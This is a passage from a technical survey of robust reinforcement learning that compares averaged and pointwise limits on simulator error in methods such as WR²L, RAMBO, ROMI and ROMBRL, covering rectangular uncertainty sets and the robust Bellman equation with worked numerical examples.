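Tests on the inverted pendulum varied the pole length from 0.3 to 3, deliberately going beyond the model set. WR²L had the best returns, although PPO and TRPO also kept a return of 1,000 over a broad range of lengths. Tests on Hopper and on Walker2D, a two-legged robot, varied the torso density. WR²L again did best overall but gave up some return for robustness.

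Further tests varied torso density and ground friction together. A larger ε widened the range of conditions the policy could handle. On HalfCheetah, a running robot that moves in a vertical plane, a policy trained with ε = 0.03 did well over a broader range than one trained with ε = 0.005.

The hardest tests drew 1,000 simulators in which all the physical parameters differed from the reference, 11 for Hopper and 21 for HalfCheetah.

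| Robot | PPO | WR²L, trained with two parameters varying | WR²L, trained with all parameters varying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Most returns near 1,000 | Most near 3,000 | Most near 3,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Returns spread almost evenly | Most near 4,500 | Most near 4,500 |

These gains are large, but this last test compares the method with PPO trained in a single simulator. A stronger comparison would be *domain randomisation*, which trains the policy in many simulators with randomly chosen parameters. Abdullah and colleagues also wanted to include EPOpt, which samples simulators and trains on the runs with the lowest returns, but could not find its code. The results therefore show that training in altered simulators helps, but not how much of the gain comes from the Wasserstein limit. No experiment compares the averaged limit with a pointwise one.

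### How much the average allows

If a model matches the reference everywhere except on 1% of the weighting distribution, its squared distance there can be as large as 100ε. For the car with ε = 0.01, that limit is 1, while switching off the brakes entirely at full pedal produces a squared distance of only 0.64. The averaged constraint would therefore admit a car whose brakes fail completely in 1% of the pairs, even if those are the pairs where failure does the most damage.

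The car's simulator cannot produce such a model, because the single number b sets the brake strength everywhere. If b is wrong at one speed, it is wrong at all speeds, and the squared distance at full pedal is always three times the average. Other simulators behave similarly near the reference if H₀ is invertible, in that the squared distance at any one pair is at most a fixed multiple of the average. The multiple may be large, but the physical parameters partly replace the constraints that the average removed. A neural network with thousands of weights can confine its errors to a small region much more easily.

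### Weights from a random policy

The multiple depends on where the weighting distribution is concentrated. With random pedal positions, the car typically hits the wall at about 13 metres per second and almost never slows to below 5. If the designer adds a second simulator parameter for brake strength below 5 metres per second, changing it has almost no effect on W, so the ellipsoid becomes extremely long in that direction. If the pool contains no slow pairs at all, H₀ has no inverse and the formula for φ* is undefined. The model set then includes cars whose brakes fail below 5 metres per second, even though the car must pass through those speeds to stop under any policy.

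The same difficulty arises with robots. A hopper that moves its joints at random soon falls over, so the pool contains few of the fast landings it makes after learning to run.

Training may also push a policy toward states where the simulator is wrong. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a swimming robot, describes a simple simulator as reliable only for the moderate movements used to fit it. Without constraints, training can push the policy beyond those movements, because it can collect reward there that the real robot would not earn. This is the study's interpretation, and its experiments do not prove it.

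If the weights come from the policy's own visits, an average can be enough to protect the return. Let V(s) be the return that the policy can expect from state s under the model P, and suppose that V is L-Lipschitz. Then

|J(π, P) − J(π, P₀)| ≤ ( γL / (1 − γ) )·√(average squared distance),

where the average is over the visitation distribution ν of π in the reference dynamics. To prove this, one replaces the reference with P one step at a time. Each replacement changes the remaining return by at most L times the Wasserstein distance at that step, and the discounted sum of these changes gives the bound.

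The guarantee is weak for long horizons. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and an average of 0.01, the return could change by 9.9, while the returns of the three simple policies for the car lie between 23 and 28. The guarantee also does not cover the car's crash cost, because that cost jumps from 0 to 1 and so has no finite L.

In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) prove a related bound for errors in the agent's observations. An earlier bound on the loss of return used the worst state, although the programs based on it computed an average. Andam and colleagues show that an average over the states the policy visits is sufficient, with a different constant. This supports averaging under the trained policy's distribution, which WR²L does not do.

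If WR²L used the current policy's distribution, it would have to re-estimate H₀ as the policy changes. For the related task of learning a simulator, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) instead uses a method that searches for the policy under which the simulator's errors are largest and reduces those errors, so that the simulator remains useful when the policy changes.

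### How far the ellipsoid can be trusted

The Taylor expansion is generally accurate only near the reference. It is exact for the car, whose W is quadratic, but not for the pole in the pendulum task. A falling pole's angular acceleration is inversely proportional to its length l. If the reference length is 1, the squared distance is proportional to (1/l − 1)², which the quadratic approximation replaces with (l − 1)².

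| Pole length | Squared distance | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.44 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 4.00 |

A limit of 0.25 on the true distance allows pole lengths from 0.67 to 2. The approximation allows 0.5 to 1.5, so it includes some short poles that violate the limit and excludes some long ones that satisfy it. The error grows with ε, which designers raise to get more robustness. A program could check for this error by measuring W at the final φ, which takes only a new set of simulator runs.

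### Keeping the limit at every pair

Hou, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint*, keep the pointwise constraint and avoid the search over models. They use a *dual* formula, which turns a minimum over distributions into a maximum over a multiplier. They write it for costs. In terms of the value V of the next state, and with a limit of ε on the squared distance, the lowest expected value at one state-action pair is

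max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[ min over z of ( V(z) + λ·‖z − y‖² ) ] − λε },

where y is a next state drawn from the reference dynamics. An adversary moves y to a worse state z and pays λ for each unit of squared distance. The program has to find only a state z for each sample and one number λ, whereas the original problem is a search over all distributions of the next state.

Suppose the state is a single number and V(z) = kz, with k > 0. For a given λ, the worst z is y − k/(2λ). The maximum over λ is at λ = k/(2√ε), which gives z = y − √ε. The adversary therefore moves the next state by the full distance the limit allows, and the value falls by k√ε.

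For the car with ε = 0.01, the adversary can change the speed by 0.1 metres per second at every step, even with the pedal released, an effect that no value of b produces. The dual formula covers every distribution within the limit, including some that make no physical sense, while WR²L is limited to models that the simulator can produce.

The multiplier λ also differs from pair to pair. The algorithm estimates it at the pairs that the agent visits, and a neural network for V generalizes the result to other states. Hou and colleagues tested the method only on the cartpole, which has four state variables and two possible actions. They compared it with the same kind of learning algorithm without the robust term. The robust policy kept the pole up for longer than the non-robust one when they raised the force of each push from 10 to around 100, but both policies failed abruptly when they raised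 the mass of the pole from 0.1 to above 1.25. They also chose the starting direction of the perturbation by hand, which required some knowledge of the task.

### Robust continuous control in 2026

Recent theory mostly keeps a separate limit at each state-action pair and uses dual formulas. In *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) give exact dual formulas for the Wasserstein distance, the KL divergence and two other measures, and prove how the final policy's error depends on the amount of data. The Wasserstein formula still requires searching the whole state space for the worst state z, which is hard in high dimensions. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) also gives each state-action pair its own set of models, and classifies WR²L as direct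 minimax training.

The KL divergence leads to a simpler formula with no search over z:

max over η > 0 of { −(1/η)·log E[ exp(−η·V(y)) ] − ε/η }.

The adversary can only change the probabilities of next states that have nonzero probability under the reference. If the next state has value 10 with probability 0.9 and value 0 with probability 0.1, a KL limit of 0.1 lets the adversary raise the probability of the bad outcome to about 0.26. The expected value then falls from 9 to 7.4.

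*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) builds a practical algorithm, RAPO, on this formula. A neural network predicts η for each state-action pair, which is faster than solving for each one. The simulators are deterministic, so a KL limit around any one of them would allow no change to its dynamics. RAPO therefore mixes the predictions of several simulators with different physical parameters and lets the adversary shift probability among them.

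RAPO also has a second limit, which resembles the averaged constraint. Each simulator k in the mixture has a weight w(k), and a single KL limit keeps all the weights together close to their starting values ρ(k). The program computes a score h(k), the average value of the next states that simulator k predicts, and sets

w(k) proportional to ρ(k)·exp(−β·h(k)),

with β as large as the limit permits. Simulators in which the policy does badly thus get more weight. The average in h(k) is over pairs that the current policy visits, whereas WR²L averages over the visits of a random policy.

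Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on Walker2D by separately scaling mass, inertia, friction and motor torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values. RAPO performed about as well as PPO between 0.8 and 1.2, the training range, and earned higher returns than PPO outside it. In a harder task, a simulated quadrotor had to move a load on a cable along a set path. In the unfamiliar conditions, the load was heavier, the cable was longer and the disturbances were stronger than in training.

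| Method | Tracking error, familiar conditions | Tracking error, unfamiliar conditions | Crashes, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

This comparison includes domain randomisation and EPOpt, which the WR²L experiments omitted, but not WR²L itself. The tracking errors exclude runs that crashed, which makes methods that crash often look better. The crash rates come from 20 episodes, so a method with no crashes could still have a true crash rate of up to about 14%.

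In these tests, the physical parameters stayed fixed within each episode. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes this as usual for methods that vary quantities such as mass and friction. A limit at each state-action pair also guards against dynamics that change from step to step, which such tests do not check.

Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, return to neural networks as models. In their formulation, the rate of change of the state is

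f̄(t, x, u) + g_ξ(t, x, u),

where x is the state, u the action, f̄ the known reference dynamics and g_ξ a correction with adjustable parameters ξ. The correction has to be Lipschitz, and ξ has to stay in a bounded set. This limits the model through its parameters, with no average over state-action pairs. Because the equations are available, the program can compute the adversary's gradient directly instead of estimating it from random perturbations as WR²L does. The bounds keep the correction from growing without limit, but they do not make it obey the laws of mechanics, which was the reason Abdullah and colleagues gave up neural network models.

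## How does an averaged constraint work on a model learned from fixed data?

WR²L can restart its simulator in any state and try any action there. In much of medicine, no accurate simulator exists and experiments are dangerous, so researchers may have only a record of past decisions and their results. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy from such a fixed dataset, without further interaction with the environment. Each entry, called a transition, records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.

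A model-based method first fits a transition model to the dataset, usually by *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the model P̂ that gives the recorded next states the highest probability. It then trains the policy on runs simulated with P̂. P̂ therefore serves as the reference dynamics, although it may be badly wrong where there are no data.

### How a policy exploits a learned model

Suppose the car's records come from gentle drivers, whose pedal positions are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A neural network trained on these records can predict gentle braking accurately and still be wrong at full pedal. If it predicts a full-pedal deceleration of 12 metres per second squared instead of the true 8, a policy trained in the model can drive at 20 metres per second until the wall is 17 metres away before braking. The real car would then hit the wall at about 11 metres per second.

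Training steers the policy towards such errors, because it favours actions whose return the model overestimates over those whose return it underestimates. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) describes how a policy learns to exploit the model's inaccuracy in areas that the dataset does not cover. One remedy is to train the policy against the worst of the models that fit the data about equally well.

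### Total variation and the model set

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, compare models by their *total variation distance*. For two distributions with densities p and q,

TV(p, q) = ½ ∫ |p(y) − q(y)| dy.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the car's next speed has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, the distance between the predictions for b = 8 and b = 7 is 0.38 at full pedal and 0.20 at half pedal. Without noise, it would be 1 whenever the driver presses the pedal, however close the two predictions are. The Wasserstein distance avoids this drawback because it shrinks as the predictions get closer.

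Let M be a class of candidate models, and let E_D be the average over the state-action pairs in the dataset. The model set is

M_D = { P in M : E_D[ TV( P̂(· | s, a), P(· | s, a) )² ] ≤ ξ },

and the policy solves

max over π of min over P in M_D of J(π, P).

This constraint has the same structure as the one in WR²L, with the dataset as the weighting distribution. In WR²L, the designer chooses the limit ε according to how much the real system might differ from the simulator. Here, the limit ξ instead reflects statistical uncertainty about the model, so it can shrink as the dataset grows.

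### Why the true dynamics belong to the set

Let P* be the true dynamics, and assume that M contains P*. Suppose that some other model in M differs from P* by an average squared distance of at least η. It can still fit n recorded transitions better than P* does, but only by luck, and the probability of that falls roughly like exp(−nη). With |M| candidates, the probability that any such model has the highest likelihood is at most about |M|·exp(−nη). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ gives

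η ≈ ln(|M|/δ) / n.

So with probability of about 1 − δ, the fitted model P̂ is within η of the true model P* on average over the distribution that produced the data. The model set M_D uses the average over the dataset itself. Uehara and Sun show that the two averages are close enough for P* to lie in M_D with high probability if ξ is a constant multiple of η.

With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 transitions, η is about 0.00017, which corresponds to a typical total variation distance of 0.013. The argument relies on the recorded pairs being independent samples, which successive pairs from one run usually are not. It also fails if no model in M matches the real system.

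### From the worst model to a guarantee

If P* is in the set, a policy's lowest return over the set is a lower bound on its true return, which is its return under P*. This holds for all policies at once.

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest lower bound on its return, and let π* be any other policy. Suppose that π* has a true return of 26 and a lower bound of 22. The lower bound of π̂ is at least 22, so its true return is too, and choosing π̂ instead of π* loses at most 4 in return. This limit depends only on how well the data determine the return of π*, so the data need not cover every policy the method might consider.

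For rewards between 0 and 1, Uehara and Sun prove that, with high probability,

J(π*, P*) − J(π̂, P*) ≤ c·(1 − γ)⁻²·√( C·ln(|M|/δ) / n ),

where c is a constant and C is the *coverage coefficient*:

C = max over P in M of E_π*[ TV(P, P*)² ] / E_ρ[ TV(P, P*)² ].

The numerator averages over the visitation distribution of π* and the denominator over the data distribution ρ. C is large if some model is accurate on the data but inaccurate in the states and actions π* visits. It is at most the largest ratio of the visitation density to the data density. If π* spends 20% of its time in a region that contains 1% of the data, the ratio there is 20. If the ratio is no higher elsewhere, the bound grows by a factor of at most √20, or about 4.5, compared with data drawn from π* itself. Twenty times as much data would make up for this.

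C can be finite even where the density ratio is infinite. The gentle drivers never press the pedal fully, so the ratio is infinite for a policy that does. But if every model in M has a single brake strength b, data on gentle braking are also informative about full braking. With the noise above, the total variation distance at pedal position a is at least a times the distance at full pedal. The average of a² in the data is 1/12, so C is at most 12. This bound does not hold for a neural network that can behave differently above half pedal.

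The bound is loose for long horizons. At γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)⁻² is 10,000, while the return cannot exceed 100. Ignoring the constant c, the example with 100,000 transitions gives a bound of 130 even for C = 1, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum return. With ten million transitions, the bound is 13 for C = 1 and 58 for C = 20. The theorem is more useful for showing how the loss depends on coverage than for certifying a particular policy.

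### How RAMBO looks for the worst model

Finding the worst model in a set with one joint limit is hard in general, and Uehara and Sun only point to approximate methods from robust planning. In *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) developed a practical algorithm for this problem, Robust Adversarial Model-Based Offline RL (RAMBO). Its model is a group of neural networks that each predict a normal distribution over the next state and reward.

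To make the model worse for the policy, RAMBO needs the derivative of the return with respect to the model's parameters φ. Let V(s′) be the expected return from the next state and Q(s, a) the expected return from the current pair. Up to a constant factor, the *model gradient* is

∇J = E[ ( r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) )·∇log P_φ(s′, r | s, a) ],

averaged over the policy's visits in the model. The bracket is positive for outcomes that are better than expected and negative for worse ones. A step against the gradient therefore makes good outcomes less likely and bad outcomes more likely.

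Suppose that one pair leads to an outcome worth 0 with probability p = 0.1 and otherwise to an outcome worth 10, so that Q = 9. The derivative with respect to p has two parts:

- The good outcome contributes 0.9 × 1 × (−1/0.9) = −1.
- The bad outcome contributes 0.1 × (−9) × (1/0.1) = −9.

The sum is −10, which matches the derivative of the expected value, 10(1 − p), with respect to p. The program raises p to lower the return. It needs only estimates of V and Q, which the policy's learning algorithm already supplies.

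Without a constraint, the model would drift away from the data. A Lagrange multiplier could enforce the limit ξ, but Rigter and colleagues use a constant weight λ instead, which they attach to the return. They also replace the total variation term with the ordinary log-likelihood, which is simpler to compute. The model then minimises

λ·J(π, P_φ) − E_D[ log P_φ(s′, r | s, a) ].

The second term keeps the model accurate on the recorded transitions. The limit ξ no longer appears, and λ controls the caution only indirectly. RAMBO's benchmark tests either omit the adversarial term or set λ to 0.0003.

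Training starts from the maximum-likelihood model and runs for 2,000 rounds. In each round, the program simulates runs of two or five steps from recorded states. It then updates the policy and its value estimates 1,000 times, using equal amounts of recorded and simulated data, before updating the model 1,000 times.

### Results on recorded robot data

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. D4RL has four datasets for each of the robots Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, generated by policies that range from random to expert. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

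RAMBO's total over the twelve datasets was 826.2, an average of 68.9. The best earlier method in the comparison, MOReL, reached 773.0. Without the adversarial updates, RAMBO's total fell to 694.4. The benefit varied greatly between robots, as the average scores over the four datasets for each robot show, all with five-step simulated runs:

| Robot | λ = 0.0003 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 72.7 | 44.2 |
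| HalfCheetah | 69.6 | 68.3 |
| Walker2D | 42.7 | 58.6 |

The adversarial term improved results considerably on Hopper, made little difference on HalfCheetah and lowered the average on Walker2D, where results also varied widely between repeated runs. Rigter and colleagues report the best of three settings for each dataset, and the best setting had λ = 0 on four of the twelve datasets.

These settings were chosen by running the trained policies in the real test environment, which a purely offline learner cannot do. Choosing them with a rule that used only the value estimates from training gave a total of 785.5, still above MOReL's.

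RAMBO did poorly on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must get through a maze. It scored a total of 67.0 over six datasets, compared with 378.0 for IQL, which learns no transition model. The other model-based methods also did badly, and Rigter and colleagues suggest that such methods may be too aggressive and run into walls.

### What the approximation gives up

The theorem applies to the exact solution of the max-min problem, but RAMBO only approximates that solution. As in WR²L, the gradient steps can stop short of the worst model. Suppose a policy's true return is 25 and its return under the worst model is 20. If training finds a model that gives 27, the estimate is above the true return and so is not a lower bound.

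Replacing total variation with likelihood weakens the link to the theory further. Uehara and Sun also analyse the set of all models whose average log-likelihood is close enough to the maximum, and state the same guarantee for it. But Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, report that two lemmas in that analysis are incorrect. Even a correct proof would not cover a fixed λ, because fixing λ does not hold the likelihood at any chosen level.

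### Where the data end

Because the constraint is averaged over the dataset, it does not limit the model at state-action pairs far from the data. This is partly intended. Rigter and colleagues illustrate it with a small problem in which actions range from −1 to 1, but the dataset contains only actions between −0.3 and 0.3. The maximum-likelihood model wrongly predicted that actions near 1 had the best outcomes, and a policy trained in it chose an action near 1. RAMBO's model predicted bad outcomes outside the recorded range, and its policy chose about 0.3, the best action in the data.

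The same freedom allows transitions that make no physical sense. A neural network fitted to the gentle drivers' records could predict that pressing the brake pedal past halfway speeds the car up, without any loss of likelihood. A policy trained against that model would never press the pedal past halfway, so the car would need 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, instead of 25 with full braking. If an obstacle appeared 30 metres ahead, the car would hit it because of this caution.

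A simple calculation shows why the weight λ is hard to set. Suppose that moving one parameter by x lowers the return by g·x and lowers the average log-likelihood by ½k·x², where k measures how strongly the data determine the parameter. RAMBO's loss is then lowest at

x = λg/k.

With λ = 0.0003, g = 100 and k = 1, the parameter moves by 0.03. If only one transition in a thousand provides information about the parameter, k is 0.001 and it moves by 30. If k is zero, the loss has no minimum and the parameter keeps moving as long as the return keeps falling. Therefore, no single λ suits both well-covered and poorly covered regions.

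*Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of instability on a HalfCheetah dataset. Values of λ up to 0.005 had no clear effect on the policy's estimated returns. At 0.05 and 0.1, the estimates diverged to very negative values, and at 0.1 the gradients also exploded and training collapsed. Rigter and colleagues had already noted that a large λ could make training unstable and a small one could have no effect. Qiao and colleagues attribute the excessive caution mainly to defining the model set only on the data, which permits arbitrarily low value estimates elsewhere.

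### Limiting how far the next state can move

Qiao and colleagues' own method, ROMI, starts from an averaged limit on the Wasserstein distance but does not follow the model gradient. For each recorded next state y, the program samples nearby states and takes the lowest value among them. This approximates

min of V(z) over all z within distance ξ of y.

The model then learns to predict next states with about that value. A larger ξ makes it more pessimistic.

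Qiao and colleagues state that the average of this minimum equals the lowest expected value over their model set, which is true if V is linear but not in general. Suppose V is 0 up to a ledge one metre away and −10 beyond it, and ξ is half a metre. No state within half a metre is beyond the ledge, so the minimum is 0. But a model that moves the next state just over the ledge with a probability slightly below one half also satisfies the limit, and its expected value is almost −5. In effect, ROMI limits how far each next state can move, and applies this limit at every recorded pair instead of on average.

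A predicted next state can have the right value but be physically wrong. ROMI therefore fits the model to the recorded transitions by weighted likelihood, and a second network adjusts the weights until the predicted values are close to the pessimistic targets. When Qiao and colleagues removed the weighting on two datasets, the model's prediction errors rose and the policy's scores fell. With the full method, estimated returns fell steadily as ξ rose from 0.01 to 10, and training did not collapse. ROMI needs more computation than RAMBO, and the designer still has to choose ξ before training.

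### Restoring the limit

Chen and colleagues keep the average over the dataset but limit the KL divergence:

E_D[ KL( P̂(· | s, a), P(· | s, a) ) ] ≤ ε.

The ROMBRL algorithm learns the Lagrange multiplier that RAMBO keeps fixed, so the limit again has a definite size. However, the model can still change freely where there are no data.

ROMBRL also updates the policy differently from RAMBO, which treats the model as fixed while updating the policy, then updates the model. ROMBRL treats the policy as a leader and the model as a follower, and adds a term to the policy's gradient that accounts for how the model will respond. In a test on one Walker2D dataset, this term alone brought only a small gain over alternating updates. Learning the multiplier and including its response in the gradient brought a much larger gain, but these two changes were not tested separately. In theory, the extra term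 is zero once the model is exactly the worst one within the limit, so it can matter only before the model reaches that point or when the calculation is approximate.

Chen and colleagues also derive how large ε must be for the set to contain the true dynamics with high probability. For continuous spaces, their result assumes that the number of records at each state-action pair in the dataset grows without limit. In practice, almost every pair in such a dataset occurs only once, so the designer still has to tune ε.

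Both successors scored higher than RAMBO in the comparisons in their own papers. The table gives average scores per dataset. The NeoRL benchmark has narrower datasets, collected with more cautious policies.

| Test | RAMBO | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL, 12 datasets | 67.0 | ROMI: 79.5 |
| NeoRL, 9 datasets | 42.5 | ROMI: 52.5 |
| D4RL, 9 datasets | 82.7 | ROMBRL: 92.8 |
| D4RL, 12 datasets, with noise in the test environment | 55.8 | ROMBRL: 77.7 |

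The scores in the third row are higher because its nine D4RL datasets include none from random policies. ROMI averaged 95.7 on the same nine datasets in Qiao and colleagues' tests.

Chen and colleagues also tested ROMBRL on a simulated fusion reactor, where the policy must make plasma properties follow a target. Its average tracking error was 47.1, compared with 68.3 for CQL, the next best method, and 167.6 for RAMBO. These averages come from only three training runs per method, and RAMBO's results varied widely between runs.

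A method can score well on D4RL without training against a worst-case model. MOBILE, which lowers the reward where its model's predictions seem uncertain, averaged 95.9 on the nine datasets without noise, above ROMBRL's 92.8. With noise, MOBILE fell to 85.3, while ROMBRL scored 93.4. RAMBO also trains against an adversarial model, but noise lowered its score from 82.7 to 66.0. One reason may be its very small λ, which allows the model to depart only slightly from the data.

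## Is it better to bound the dynamics pair by pair or all together?

WR²L and RAMBO control the model's error as an average over many state-action pairs, whereas most theoretical work sets a separate limit at each pair. The choice affects how hard it is to find the worst allowed model and how cautious the resulting policy is. With finitely many states and actions, separate limits make the worst model much easier to find.

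### Rectangular model sets

A model set is *(s, a)-rectangular* if the choice of next-state distribution at one pair never restricts the choice at another. The set is then a product,

𝒫 = ∏ 𝒫(s, a) over all pairs (s, a),

where 𝒫(s, a) contains the distributions allowed at that pair. The name comes from geometry. In a rectangle, the range of y is the same for every x, while in a disc it depends on x.

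The pointwise limit D( P(· | s, a), P₀(· | s, a) ) ≤ ε gives a rectangular set if every combination of allowed distributions is a model. The car's simulator cannot produce every combination because the single number b sets the braking at all speeds, so its model set is not rectangular even under a pointwise limit.

An *s-rectangular* set keeps the states independent but may link the actions within a state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example where such a link changes the best policy. One action leads to a good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and an adversary picks p between 0 and 1 after seeing the policy. If the policy always takes the same action, the adversary can stop it from ever reaching the good state, but a policy that picks each action half the time gets there with probability 0.5 for any p. With an (s, a)-rectangular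 set, the adversary could make both actions fail, so randomising would not help.

### The robust Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the highest return that a policy can guarantee from state s against every model in the set. For an (s, a)-rectangular set with finitely many states and actions, V satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of { r(s, a) + γ·E[ V(s′) ] },

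where s′ is drawn from P. Each minimum involves only one pair. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a program solves 10,000 small problems instead of a single problem with ten million unknown probabilities.

Since V appears on both sides, the program starts from any guess, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess and repeats. The *robust Bellman operator* T is the rule that turns one guess into the next. Suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most d at every state. Under any one model, their expected values at the next state also differ by at most d, so the expressions in braces differ by at most γd. Taking a minimum and then a maximum cannot widen this gap. Hence

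max over s of |TV(s) − TW(s)| ≤ γ · max over s of |V(s) − W(s)|.

An operator with this property is a *contraction*, and applying it repeatedly leads to the same limit from any starting guess. With γ = 0.99, about 230 applications reduce the error tenfold.

Grand-Clément explains the role of rectangularity by treating the adversary as the agent of a second MDP. In each state, the adversary's action is to choose the transition probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the original agent's. A policy in an MDP can choose its action in each state independently, and an s-rectangular set lets the adversary do the same. Finding the worst model for a fixed policy is then no harder in principle than solving an MDP.

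The contraction argument does not use rectangularity, so the iteration also converges for other model sets, but it may converge to the wrong value. Grand-Clément proves that for a convex set, meaning one that contains all mixtures of its members, the iteration gives the correct value for every reward, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular.

### One unknown shared by two steps

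A sailing boat needs an east wind to reach an island and a west wind the next day to return. Each day, independently, the wind blows from the east with probability p and from the west with probability 1 − p. The sailor knows only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

If p is the same on both days, the trip succeeds with probability p(1 − p). The worst case is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, at either end of the range. If the adversary can choose p separately for each day, it sets p = 0.4 for the outward trip and p = 0.6 for the return. The trip then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

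The robust Bellman equation gives 0.16 in both cases. It first finds the lowest chance of getting home from the island, 0.4, then multiplies it by the lowest chance of reaching the island, also 0.4. The calculation does not account for the fact that these minima occur at different values of p. The result is still a valid lower bound, but it is a third below the true worst case.

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) studies a similar problem with a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable channels. At each position, a message gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the weights v₁ and v₂ are known but the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are not. If measurements at two positions show that each reliability lies between 0.7 and 0.9, then the probability at an unvisited position with weights of one half must also lie in that range.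 A method that treats the positions as independent has no data for the unvisited position, so it must allow any probability from 0 to 1.

The coupled set is tighter but makes the problem harder to solve, so Schnitzer and colleagues replace it with simpler sets that contain it. Any return that a policy guarantees over a larger set also holds over the original one. Their sets are still substantially tighter than those built from independent intervals.

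When a shared parameter stays fixed, the agent may also be able to learn it. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, and the next state is the first one with probability p, whatever the agent does. At each step the agent bets on whether the state will change. A correct bet gives a reward of 1 if the state changes and 0 if it does not, and a wrong bet gives a reward of −1. At γ = 0.99, the best policy without memory guarantees a return of −33.3. A policy that remembers an early state and then bets that this state is the more likely one guarantees −25.2. Memory does not improve the guarantee when the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular.

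### A shared error budget

An averaged constraint couples all the pairs through one error budget. Suppose two pairs have equal weight and the average squared distance is limited to 0.01. A model with a squared distance of 0.02 at the first pair and 0 at the second satisfies the limit, as does a model with these values swapped. But a model that combines the first model's error at the first pair with the second model's error at the second has an average of 0.02 and violates the limit. The set of allowed models is therefore not rectangular, and an adversary that chooses the model at one pair needs to know how much of the budget the other pairs use.

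For general non-rectangular sets, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, credit this result to Wiesemann and colleagues (2013). Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, add that it holds even with finitely many states and a set defined by linear inequalities.

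Grand-Clément gives a short proof that uses a traveller on a network of one-way roads between n towns. The traveller makes no decisions, starts at home and earns 1 on every visit home. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities into each town must sum to 1, just like those out of it. The condition on incoming probabilities couples the towns and limits the average time between visits home to n steps. The return is therefore at least

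1 / (1 − γⁿ),

or 2.91 for four towns and γ = 0.9. The adversary can reach this minimum only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Finding the worst case therefore also settles whether such a round trip exists, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a standard NP-hard problem. Without the condition on incoming probabilities, the set would be rectangular and the robust Bellman equation would solve the problem.

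The proof needs a separate coupling condition for each town, whereas an averaged constraint has only one in total. It therefore does not show that every averaged constraint is hard. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use this difference. Their set puts one limit β on the whole table of transition probabilities:

‖P − P₀‖ₚ ≤ β.

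For p = 2, this bounds the sum of the squared errors at all pairs, so it is an averaged constraint with equal weights. They split the budget into an allowance b(s, a) for each pair. Each way of splitting it gives an (s, a)-rectangular set, and the original set is the union of all of these. The worst-case return is then

J(π, P₀) − γ · max over b and k of { ⟨k, V⟩·⟨d, b⟩ / (1 + γ⟨k, V_b⟩) }.

Here k is the direction in which the adversary shifts probability between next states, and V contains the policy's values under the reference model. The inner product ⟨k, V⟩ measures how much value a shift in that direction removes. The term ⟨d, b⟩ weights each pair's allowance by that pair's expected discounted number of visits, and V_b is the value function with b as the reward. All of these quantities come from the reference model, so the program does not have to solve a new MDP for each candidate.

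The formula assumes finitely many states and actions, and a β small enough that no error makes a probability negative. No positive β meets this condition if the reference assigns zero probability to any next state, so the result does not cover deterministic simulators such as the car's.

Another way to handle a budget is to include the unused part in the state. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which Grand-Clément also covers, the adversary may depart from the reference at most k times during a run. Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which succeeds with probability 0.9 under the reference and 0.5 after a departure. The whole task succeeds with probability 0.35 under the reference and 0.19 with one departure, but only 0.001 if the adversary can depart at every step. A robust Bellman equation works once the state includes the number of departures so far, but the agent must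 be able to observe each departure. The method also does not directly apply to WR²L's constraint, whose budget covers pairs that a run may never visit.

### Why relaxing the two kinds of limit has opposite effects

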